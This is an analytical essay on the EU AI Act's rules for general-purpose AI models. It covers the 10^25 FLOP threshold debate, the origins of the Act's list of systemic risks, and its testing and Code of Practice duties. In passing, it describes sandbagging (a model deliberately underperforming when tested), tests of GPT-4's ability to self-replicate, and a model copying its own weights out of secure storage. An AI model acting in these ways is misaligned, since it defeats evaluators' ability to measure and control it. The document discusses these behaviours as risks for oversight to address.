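The European Commission has since given a more general justification, saying that the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the best so far and that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate that GPT-4 cost about $63 million to train. At that cost, few companies could reach the threshold in 2023 without substantial investment.

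### The case for 10^24

Two days after the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) that the threshold was ten times too high. He thought that only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25. A threshold of 10^24 would also have covered GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. He thought models of that size already posed safety and cybersecurity risks too serious to leave to self-regulation. Under the 10^25 threshold, most powerful models would have to meet only the basic transparency and copyright duties, which Hacker called "extremely toothless".

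Hacker argued, partly on economic grounds, that it is cheaper for a developer to fix a flaw in its model once than for a thousand companies that build on the model to fix it separately. This makes the developer what lawyers and economists call the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. The argument applies however advanced a model is, so Hacker wanted mandatory red teaming and protection against illegal content for all foundation models, including small ones.

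In the statement's strictest proposal, Hacker recommended banning the open release of models at around 10^23 FLOP, because studies had shown that anyone who can download a model can easily remove its safeguards. On the estimates above, the ban could have covered both Llama 2 and BLOOM. Stanford had graded BLOOM highest for openness six months earlier.

Hacker cited a study in which The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated that complying with the rules would add roughly 1% to the total development cost of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Hacker concluded that even smaller European firms such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford to comply.

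This estimate may be optimistic. If a training run at 10^25 costs tens of millions of euros, one at 10^24 costs perhaps a few million, and 1% of that is a few tens of thousands. Total development costs also include salaries and failed experiments, so 1% of the total would be higher. It still might not pay for many rounds of testing by outside experts in chemistry, biology and hacking, which Hacker also wanted. Such testing costs mainly the experts' time, so it does not get proportionally cheaper for smaller models.

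Some of the published tests support Hacker's view that there was nothing special about GPT-4's level. Europol's specialists, for example, found criminal uses of ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5. A lawmaker worried about phishing or simple malicious code would therefore have had reason to include GPT-3.5, while one worried about what might come after GPT-4 would have had reason to start at GPT-4 or above. Choosing a threshold required deciding which worry should come first, and the test results were not enough to decide that.

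### The dispute over compute thresholds

Scholars have since debated whether training compute is a sensible basis for such rules. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends it as the best first filter available, because more compute tends to bring more capability, developers can calculate it before they train a model, and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler think a threshold should only identify the models that deserve closer examination, and that tests should then determine which safeguards those models need.

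Training computation is also hard to hide. ORCG stresses that large chip clusters take up space and use a lot of electricity. Only a few companies, such as Microsoft and Google, rent out the infrastructure needed to train the most advanced models, and only a few design or make the chips. A regulator could therefore check a developer's claims by auditing these companies. A developer has much more control over a benchmark score, because it can train a model on similar questions or choose the most flattering way to run the test.

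Developers have to plan and reserve computation in advance, as a recital in the Act notes. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the recital to mean that providers should know before training ends that they will pass the threshold. They can then prepare their risk assessment before they release the model to the public.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the opposing case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between computation and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi that was soon outperformed by much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion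 tokens, so the rule gives 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of Falcon's total. This example is stronger than comparisons of parameter counts alone because the better model also used less computation.

DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, is a more striking case. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the Act's threshold. DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well as leading closed models, including GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. Under Hacker's threshold, the provider of such a model would have had to meet the stricter duties. Under the Act, it would have had to do so only if the Commission designated the model.

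Developers can also improve a model after the main training run by fine-tuning it, training it on a stronger model's answers, connecting it to tools, or letting it use more computation on each question. These methods may add a lot of ability with little extra training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, that is over 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than it took to train GPT-3.5, while removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

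These objections are weaker if training compute is used only to decide which models to examine first, as Heim and Koessler propose. But even then, a fixed threshold will miss more of the capable models if training methods improve.

Better training methods can justify moving the threshold in either direction. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in a little over two years, so by early 2026 a developer could match a late-2023 model of 10^25 FLOP with about 10^24. The threshold should therefore fall over time if GPT-4's abilities were dangerous in themselves, but rise if the aim is to regulate only the leading models, because their developers now use far more computation.

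The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the second approach. As the most advanced models improve, GPT-4's level of capability will no longer meet the definition, even if it is no less risky. The 10^25 threshold for the presumption stays the same unless the Commission changes it.

### Pressure to raise the number

The negotiators expected the threshold to become outdated. The November draft let the Commission update it through implementing acts. The December text switched to delegated acts, which the Commission adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. That text said the Commission "is empowered" to amend the thresholds, while the adopted version, which *Article 51, EU AI Act* reproduces, says it "shall adopt" delegated acts "when necessary". The listed reasons include better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty,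 though "when necessary" leaves the Commission considerable discretion over when it applies.

By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France had a direct interest because the French company Mistral had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for its Large 2 model a year earlier, by Epoch AI's estimate. One lobbying submission in Germany asked for the threshold to be raised to 10^26, ideally before the rules began to apply that August. The presidency's draft of November 2023 had used the same number.

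Some experts known for their concern about AI risk also supported a revision, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wanted it combined with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital laws, and it could do so by changing the threshold through a delegated act.

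The threshold no longer singles out one or two models. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10^25 by June 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a second-hand count of just over 30 for May 2026, which is almost certainly too low because Epoch AI had already counted that many a year earlier. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

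Raising the threshold once would not solve the problem for long. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They found that a threshold set at a fixed fraction of the largest training run so far would capture a much steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year. Such a threshold would fit the Act's definition better than any fixed number, but companies would find it harder to plan around, because a competitor's training run could change their legal position.

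Regulators could instead test capabilities directly, as the presidency had hoped to do once the tools existed. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published work on this approach in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). So the Commission was at least exploring a replacement for the compute proxy it had relied on in 2023.

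The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review" in a footnote in May 2026. At about the same time, the AI Office published answers to common questions, including how the threshold relates to systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026). The threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25 in late July. On 18 November, national officials and the Commission discussed recent technological developments at a meeting of the AI Board, which coordinates the Act's application across member states. Uuk (2026) mentions no decision on the threshold in the meeting summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, and there was no public sign of a new threshold by early December.

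The same newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, two other organisations and several researchers and MEPs. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers report about their models, including their use of computation. Three years after the Commission left companies to determine whether they had passed 10^25, whether the Act's most demanding duties applied still depended on the companies' own declarations.

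## Where the Act's list of systemic risks came from

Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk, so they need to know which dangers count. The Act defines systemic risk abstractly, and the most specific guidance is in Recital 110, which names dangers such as chemical weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. EU drafters took most of this list from a voluntary code that the G7 agreed on 30 October 2023. The G7 had based its list on commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House that July. Matching text in the documents shows both of these links. It is plausible that the tests of GPT-4 also shaped the White House list, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

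### One list in several documents

Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties by themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page first lists broad harms, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists factors that affect the risk, such as a model's capabilities, reach, autonomy and access to tools, and how easily people can remove its guardrails. The rest lists more specific dangers that "international approaches have so far identified".

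The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December 2023 contained an almost finished version of the recital. Later changes were small, such as deleting "otherwise harmful" content from the broad kinds of harm.

The table compares the Act's list of systemic risks with the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The EU's draft and final versions are identical in these rows.

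| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | EU draft of 6 December and final recital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and control | Not in the list | Not in the list | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Weapons | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" | Same as the G7 |
| Stages of making a weapon | "design, acquisition, or use" | "design acquisition, or use" | Same as the G7 |
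| Hacking | "aid vulnerability discovery" | "enable vulnerability discovery" | The G7's verb, rearranged |
| Physical systems | "control physical systems" | "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | Same as the G7 |
| Copying | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Same as the G7 |
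| Bias | "bias and discrimination" | "harmful bias and discrimination" | Same as the G7 |
| Disinformation and privacy | Not in the list | "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | Same as the G7 |
| Chain reactions | Not in the list | "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" | Same as the G7 |

The G7 clearly worked from the American text. Both documents even add, in the same words, that hacking skills "could also have useful defensive applications". The borrowing is unsurprising, since the Biden administration had announced in July that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct.

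Shared wording helps trace the list from the G7 to the EU. The White House wrote "design, acquisition", the G7 dropped the comma, and the recital repeats the error. The recital also repeats the G7's full clause on chain reactions, including its odd reference to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", which two groups of drafters are unlikely to have written independently. The December draft kept the G7's instruction to "devote attention" to these risks, and the final version changed it to "pay attention".

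The influence may have run in both directions, because the European Commission helped to write the G7 code. The Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles and a Code* (2023) explains that the EU developed the principles jointly with the G7 countries, and that the Commission had worked on the code since announcing the plan in May 2023. Some of the G7's additions to the American list, such as disinformation and chain reactions, could therefore have come from the EU. The December text credited "international approaches" for a list that the Commission had helped to write a few weeks earlier.

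The item on misuse and control has a different source. The same phrase is in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a summit in Britain on 1 November 2023. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is also very close to the declaration's description of frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Spanish presidency adopted the definition only after the summit, in its draft of 28 November, so part of its wording probably came from the summit too.

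### The link to the tests of GPT-4

In the White House and G7 documents, the list sets out what companies should test for. The seven companies promised to red-team their new models with independent experts and to give "significant attention" to five subjects: weapons, hacking, the use of tools, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) repeated the list for a second group of companies, but included each subject only where it was relevant to the model. EU drafters used this list of testing subjects to describe systemic risk.

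OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 covers all five subjects in some form but differs from the White House list. OpenAI's testers had looked at nuclear weapons, which the White House left out. The White House added the control of physical systems, while the card's main example of tool use was a search for chemicals. The White House also didn't copy any distinctive phrase from the card, whereas Parliament's research service had done so in March.

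The administration had other reasons to worry about hacking and biological weapons. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* reports that senior US cybersecurity officials feared that criminals or hostile states would use future models to plan attacks. Two senators had proposed a law to examine whether advanced AI could help people develop bioweapons. Bias had been a standard concern about AI for years.

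The inclusion of self-replication is the best evidence for a link to GPT-4, because in 2023 few people outside AI safety research had discussed language models that copy themselves. The Alignment Research Center's test was the best-known attempt to find out whether one could. OpenAI, which had arranged the test and published the result, was one of the seven companies that made the commitments. Anthropic, another of the seven, had also worked with the centre.

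The idea was also spreading through research papers. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and many co-authors listed "self-proliferation" among the dangerous abilities that developers should test for. The co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. People at three of the seven companies therefore knew the idea well two months before the commitments.

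Self-replication could have reached the White House list this way, but the commitments do not say who drafted the list or why any item was included. They mention GPT-4 only as an example of the current frontier. OpenAI wrote in *Moving AI governance forward* that the White House had coordinated the process, and promised research on assessing dangerous capabilities that could help inform regulation. This is consistent with OpenAI having contributed its experience of testing GPT-4, but does not confirm it.

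Later writers have discussed the GPT-4 test and the G7's self-replication clause together without showing a connection. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, described the test in its report on the clause but did not say how the clause came about. Kutterer compares the Act with a July 2023 paper on regulating frontier models, which suggested that any model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 FLOP could have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Kutterer could not tell whether these were the same as the Act's high-impact capabilities. The comparison is useful for the history of the compute threshold, but it doesn't explain why the Act lists the risks it does.

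GPT-4 could not copy itself in the Alignment Research Center's test, but self-replication still belonged on the list. The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than those already released, including GPT-4, so the list ought to include some dangerous abilities that existing models lacked.

If the test influenced the list, it probably did so by showing that experts took the danger seriously and had a way to look for it. In that case, the item could have been listed whether GPT-4 succeeded or failed, though a success might have led to something much stronger than a mention in a recital.

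### What the negotiators added to Parliament's risks

In June, Parliament had wanted providers to deal with risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The Act kept most of these in some form. Its definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and Recital 110 mentions democratic processes, discrimination and disinformation.

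Neither the definition nor the recital mentions the environment or the rule of law. Environmental concerns remained elsewhere in the chapter. The December draft required providers of models with systemic risk to report energy use, and the adopted law requires the technical documentation to include it.

The negotiators mainly added weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and chain reactions. Parliament's plenary debates that summer had not covered the use of AI for weapons or hacking, and the presidency's October note had described systemic risks in much more general terms. The more technical dangers thus entered the Act's description of systemic risk late, through international texts on voluntary testing, adding to the political and social harms that Parliament had stressed.

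A change made after 6 December broadened the definition of systemic risk. The draft described systemic risks as having both a significant impact on the market because of a model's reach and harmful effects on health, rights or society. In the adopted law, the significant impact can come from either the reach or the harmful effects. Both versions say the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, a phrase that later caused a dispute.

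### Which risks companies must assess

Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and they had to turn the definition and the recital into instructions for companies.

Later drafts gave less weight to risks to rights and democracy. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, reports that the first draft treated large-scale disinformation and discrimination as systemic risks. The second kept discrimination and replaced disinformation with large-scale manipulation, such as election interference. The third, published in March 2025, listed discrimination and risks to democracy only "for potential consideration". The official summary called them additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

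On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, wrote that making it voluntary to consider these risks was "never the intention of the trilogue agreement". Five signatories were sitting MEPs and two were former MEPs. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the Spanish presidency in the negotiations. Dragoş Tudorache, Benifei's co-rapporteur, did not sign.

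In the signatories' view, a model enters the stricter tier because of its capabilities or reach, but its provider must then assess every systemic risk, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess such risks. They also cited EU case law under which only the legislature can set a law's essential rules, and argued that a code could not narrow what the legislature had agreed.

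A footnote in the letter quotes Recital 110 but skips from discriminatory content to bias, leaving out weapons, hacking, physical systems and self-replication. The signatories had little reason to include those dangers, since the drafters had not made addressing them voluntary. The quoted part is close to what Parliament had asked for in June 2023.

The letter is good evidence of what several negotiators wanted, because members of the centre-right, social democrats, liberals and Greens wrote it with the Council's representative. But they wrote it 15 months after the deal, during a new political fight. Benifei told Meyer that there was pressure from the United States and that weakening the code would never satisfy the Trump administration.

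The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter read the Act differently. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that a risk must be specific to capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. They had drafted the chapter assuming that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and they wanted the Commission to state that those duties covered only risks specific to frontier models.

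The Act partly supports each side. Its definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, in words that the letter does not quote. Kutterer had asked in January 2024 whether this wording would exclude known risks of smaller models even if those risks became systemic. Discrimination is one example, because much weaker models also produce discriminatory output. But the recital lists discriminatory content and disinformation, so it is hard to believe that the legislators meant to exclude them.

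The final version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), came out in July 2025. Four risks have a special status in it: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers following the code must always assess these four and are also expected to identify other systemic risks. For those, the drafters supplied examples that companies must draw on when they compile their own list. The items in Recital 110 ended up in different places:

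| Item in Recital 110 | What companies that sign the code must do |
|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Always assess it |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Always assess them |
| Offensive hacking | Always assess it |
| Control of physical systems | Consider it as a possible source of risk |
| Self-replication and training other models | Assess them as possible causes of loss of control |
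| Bias and discrimination | Consider discrimination when compiling their own list |
| Disinformation | Always assess strategic manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers; consider other false content |
| Privacy | Consider it when compiling their own list |
| Chain reactions | Take them into account when judging whether a risk is systemic |

The final code gave rights and democracy more weight than the March draft, but less than the signatories had wanted. It also restored the environment as an example to consider. Companies have to consider risks to rights and democracy, but they can leave one out if they conclude that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Carey objects more generally to the way the Act delegates such judgments, because it lets private companies decide much of what systemic risk means.

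The drafters again cited "international approaches" when they chose the four compulsory risks, but that cannot explain why they left out bias, which is in the White House commitments, the G7 code and the recital. The requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities explains the omission better, because the Code of Practice lists discriminatory bias among a model's tendencies, separately from its capabilities. Testers can at least try to measure whether a model can help with weapons, hack computers, copy itself or persuade people, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 had covered all four.

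The code's rules on serious incidents give more weight to rights. A company must report within 15 days if it learns that its model was involved in a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The limit is five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage.

According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and Michael McNamara, the co-chairs of Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the final code as a compromise and a "first level of protection", but worried about how the Commission and companies would implement it.

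## What role the final law gives to tests

The adopted AI Act uses tests in two ways. Providers of models with systemic risk must test those models and try to make them misbehave. Test results can also move a model into or out of that class, although the amount of training computation decides where it starts. A short guide by the European Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (2025), describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". This fits the Act's definitions, but in practice the strictest rules can apply to a model before anyone has measured its capabilities.

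### How testing became a duty

Negotiators rewrote the testing rules in each draft of late 2023:

| Text | Providers of all the models covered | Providers of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's position, 14 June | Evaluate the model and test it extensively | No separate duties |
| Presidency's note, 17 October | Run standard benchmarks; document internal red teaming | Red teaming by outside testers approved by the AI Office; independent audits |
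| Presidency's draft, 28 November | Evaluate the model; document the results and any red teaming | No further testing duty |
| Draft of 6 December | Document the testing process and evaluation results | Evaluate the model; conduct and document adversarial testing |
| Adopted Act | As in the December draft | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing |

The November draft by the Council of the EU required every provider to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers of models with systemic risk also had to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, and help the Commission draw up codes of practice. Assessing the risks would have been hard without some testing, but providers could have chosen their own methods, and red teaming was no longer compulsory.

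The presidency told the member states' ambassadors that this draft contained "only very limited obligations". Its note did not explain why the draft dropped the outside testers, but the reason was probably that France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for the models at the time.

Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* limited the evaluation duty to models with systemic risk and added adversarial testing for those models. Drafters may have made these changes in two steps, writing the testing clause while every provider still had to evaluate its model, then overlooking a cross-reference when they moved the evaluation duty. The clause calls for adversarial testing "in addition to or as part of" the duty in Article C(1)(a). That article covered model evaluation in the November draft, but in the December text it covers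 technical documentation, which fits the clause less well.

The November draft would have required OpenAI to evaluate both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not to red-team either. The December text would have required it to evaluate and red-team GPT-4, if outside estimates of that model's computation are right. OpenAI would not have had to evaluate GPT-3.5 unless the Commission designated it.

Article 55 of the adopted law requires model evaluation to include adversarial testing, to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Recital 114, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that providers should evaluate a model particularly before first putting it on the market. It mentions both internal and independent external testing, "as appropriate". A company can therefore meet the duty with its own staff. The law leaves out the presidency's October proposal to have the AI Office approve the testers.

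Article 55 requires providers to reduce the risks they find, but it does not specify any test result that would keep a model off the market.

Article 53 requires providers of other general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and the results of its evaluation, but the Act does not require them to evaluate it. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement.

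### What the drafters took from developers

In the November and December drafts, a footnote to the documentation duty reads "add a recital referring to the possibility to use model cards". Google researchers had proposed model cards in 2018, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 is a longer document of the same kind. The drafters evidently expected companies to reuse documents they already wrote.

The footnote probably dates from the November negotiations, when the Commission added model cards to its compromise. The adopted Act mentions model cards only in Recital 89, as good practice for developers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

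The annex on technical documentation is closer to what OpenAI published. In the November draft, the whole annex applied to every provider. The December text limited the items on evaluation and red teaming to models with systemic risk, and this became Section 2 of the Act's Annex XI. The table compares the annex in the December text with OpenAI's documents on GPT-4:

| What a provider has to document | What OpenAI published about GPT-4 |
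|---|---|
| Evaluation methods, measures and results | Exam and benchmark scores, refusal results and toxicity rates |
| Internal or external adversarial testing, such as red teaming | An account of the work of more than 50 outside experts |
| Alignment and fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback | A description of training on human feedback |
| The model's architecture and number of parameters | Withheld |
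| The training data and where it came from | A general description |
| The computation used in training | Withheld |

An earlier version of the annex gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. In this method, people's ratings of answers guide further training, and it was the main way to turn language models into chatbots like ChatGPT. Whoever added the example knew how leading companies built and tested their products. The example is not in the adopted annex.

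That person need not have used the GPT-4 system card, since Parliament had already recommended model evaluation and red teaming in June, and Anthropic and other companies were publishing similar material. The G7's code of conduct is probably the closest source for the final wording. The G7 had called for "internal and independent external testing measures" such as red teaming, and Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing". The December text, which restored the duty after the November draft had dropped it, is also the first of these drafts to include the G7's list of risks. But the presidency had proposed compulsory red teaming on 17 October, before the G7 agreed its code, so the idea did not start with the G7.

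Developers' practice was clearly the template for the testing duties. The GPT-4 system card was a prominent example of that practice, but it may have influenced the Act only indirectly, such as through the company commitments and the G7 code. The duties do not depend on what GPT-4's testers found. If they had found the model harmless, the G7 could still have called for red teaming, because nobody knows a test's result beforehand.

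OpenAI published pairs of answers from before and after it added safeguards, which suggested that testing could reveal problems early enough for a company to fix them. Article 55 gives adversarial testing the same purpose, so the findings may have helped in this more modest way. But the pairs were evidence that testing worked, not that GPT-4 was dangerous, and no known document shows a negotiator citing them.

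Anyone could read OpenAI's system card, the Act's template, but a provider can satisfy Annex XI without publishing any test results. It only has to give the required documentation to the AI Office and national authorities when they ask for it. Parliament had wanted providers to publish test results in an EU database, but the Act doesn't require this.

### How test results can override computation

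Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which are to be evaluated with tools "including indicators and benchmarks". A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities unless someone shows otherwise. *Recital 111* adds that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

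Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can try to disprove the presumption by arguing that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what such an argument requires. Providers should estimate a model's total computation before its main training run begins, so they may have to notify the Commission before there is a model to test. They can therefore submit forecast benchmark results as well as actual ones. The Commission suggests basing forecasts on scaling analyses, which predict a large model's performance from that of smaller ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. It also strongly advises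 providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools.

The provider has to supply the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP inefficiently and produced a model well behind the leaders would have a reasonable case. A provider that used 20 times as much compute would find it much harder to persuade the Commission, even if its model had similar scores.

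The Commission expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to rise as the best models improve. The provider of a new model with GPT-4's abilities could therefore use benchmark results to show that the model is now well below that bar.

The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. OpenAI found that GPT-4 answered forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That finding would not have helped in a rebuttal, because it largely reflects how well GPT-4 had learned to refuse, which is a safeguard.

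The Alignment Research Center's finding that GPT-4 failed to replicate itself would have been more relevant, since it concerns an underlying ability. But GPT-4 was among the most advanced models of 2023, so it had high-impact capabilities by definition. OpenAI would have had to show that the model posed no systemic risk despite those capabilities. The guidelines allow such an argument but give no example of one that would succeed.

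A provider has to meet all the duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much more capable. The Commission can still designate the model later.

Designation is the way to bring in a model that the threshold misses. The Commission can designate a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, the first four of which appear in an excerpt from the AI Act. Negotiators expanded this annex considerably in the last days before the deal. The November draft had three short entries:

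- the number of parameters, or the quality or size of the dataset
- the cost of training
- performance benchmarks

The December text added entries on computation, the types of input and output, and the number of users. It also expanded the entry on benchmarks to cover how many tasks a model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use. This expansion is not specific evidence of the GPT-4 system card's influence, since Kai Zenner, for example, had already proposed counting the tasks a model can do without extra training. The entry on inputs and outputs mentions biological sequences, such as DNA. Five weeks earlier, President Biden's executive order had set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on such data.

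Annex XIII does not set a score for any test or a weight for any criterion. The Commission could therefore designate one model mainly because of its test results and another mainly because of its millions of users.

Outside researchers can influence a designation through the scientific panel. The Commission selects the panel's experts, who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. In the November draft, an alert had to give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. A university's test results could supply those facts. The Commission does not have to designate a model after an alert.

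The Commission could also give tests a more regular role through delegated acts. Article 51 lets it amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators, so a high enough score could trigger the rules just as computation does. Until the Commission adopts such an act, only computation triggers notification under its guidelines, both for new models and for large modifications of existing ones.

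### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, and it matches the leading models on well-known benchmarks. By its developer's account, DeepSeek-V3 was a real model of this kind. The rules would apply as follows:

1. The presumption does not apply, because the model used less than 10^25 FLOP.
2. The model may still have systemic risk under Article 51, since capabilities that match those of the most advanced models are high-impact capabilities.
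3. According to the guidelines, the company does not have to notify the Commission, because no delegated act has made a benchmark result a trigger.
4. The Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It would have to consider the test results along with the other criteria in Annex XIII.
5. The stricter duties begin when the Commission informs the company of its decision. After six months, the company can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

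Steps 2 and 3 are hard to reconcile. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission if its model meets the condition on high-impact capabilities, even if the model is below the compute threshold. On a strict reading, the company should have recognised that its model matched the leading models, and it could be fined for failing to notify. Its duties would then have begun when the model first met the condition, rather than when the Commission designated it.

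The Commission is unlikely to take this view, because it has promised to base enforcement on its guidelines. But only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the guidelines do not bind the Court.

It is also hard to decide whether the model matches the leading models. It might equal them in mathematics but lag in biology or in long tasks with many steps, and no official set of tests settles which results matter. The company could stress the weak results, while the Commission could give more weight to the strong ones.

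Suppose a second company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre model. It has to notify the Commission before training starts, meet the stricter duties and produce the evidence for an exemption. The first company's model is more capable, but the Commission has to collect the evidence for applying the stricter duties to it. Test results can change a model's classification in either direction, but until someone presents convincing results, the classification depends on training compute.

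The first company's model could therefore be on the market for months without the stricter duties. If the model is closed, the AI Office can ask for the company's documentation, including its evaluation results. If it is open-source, the company may not have to keep that documentation, but anyone can download the model and test it.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 leaves most details of testing to codes and technical standards. The main guide is currently the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the European Commission that they comply in other adequate ways. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that following an approved code is a way to demonstrate compliance but does not create a legal presumption of it.

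Signatories must use evaluation methods at least as good as the state of the art. The Code's examples include question sets, benchmarks, practical tasks, red teaming and "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people do something. OpenAI's trial with biologists and students was one such study.

The Code also requires testers to seriously try to bring out a model's full abilities and to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it could because it is being tested. Poor access to a model can also hide its abilities, which is why the Alignment Research Center's negative result for GPT-4 was only preliminary.

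Companies that sign the Code must normally bring in independent outside evaluators as well as testing the model themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. For these companies, the Code restores much of the outside testing that the presidency proposed in October 2023 and dropped in November, but it lets them choose the evaluators, whereas the presidency wanted the AI Office to approve them.

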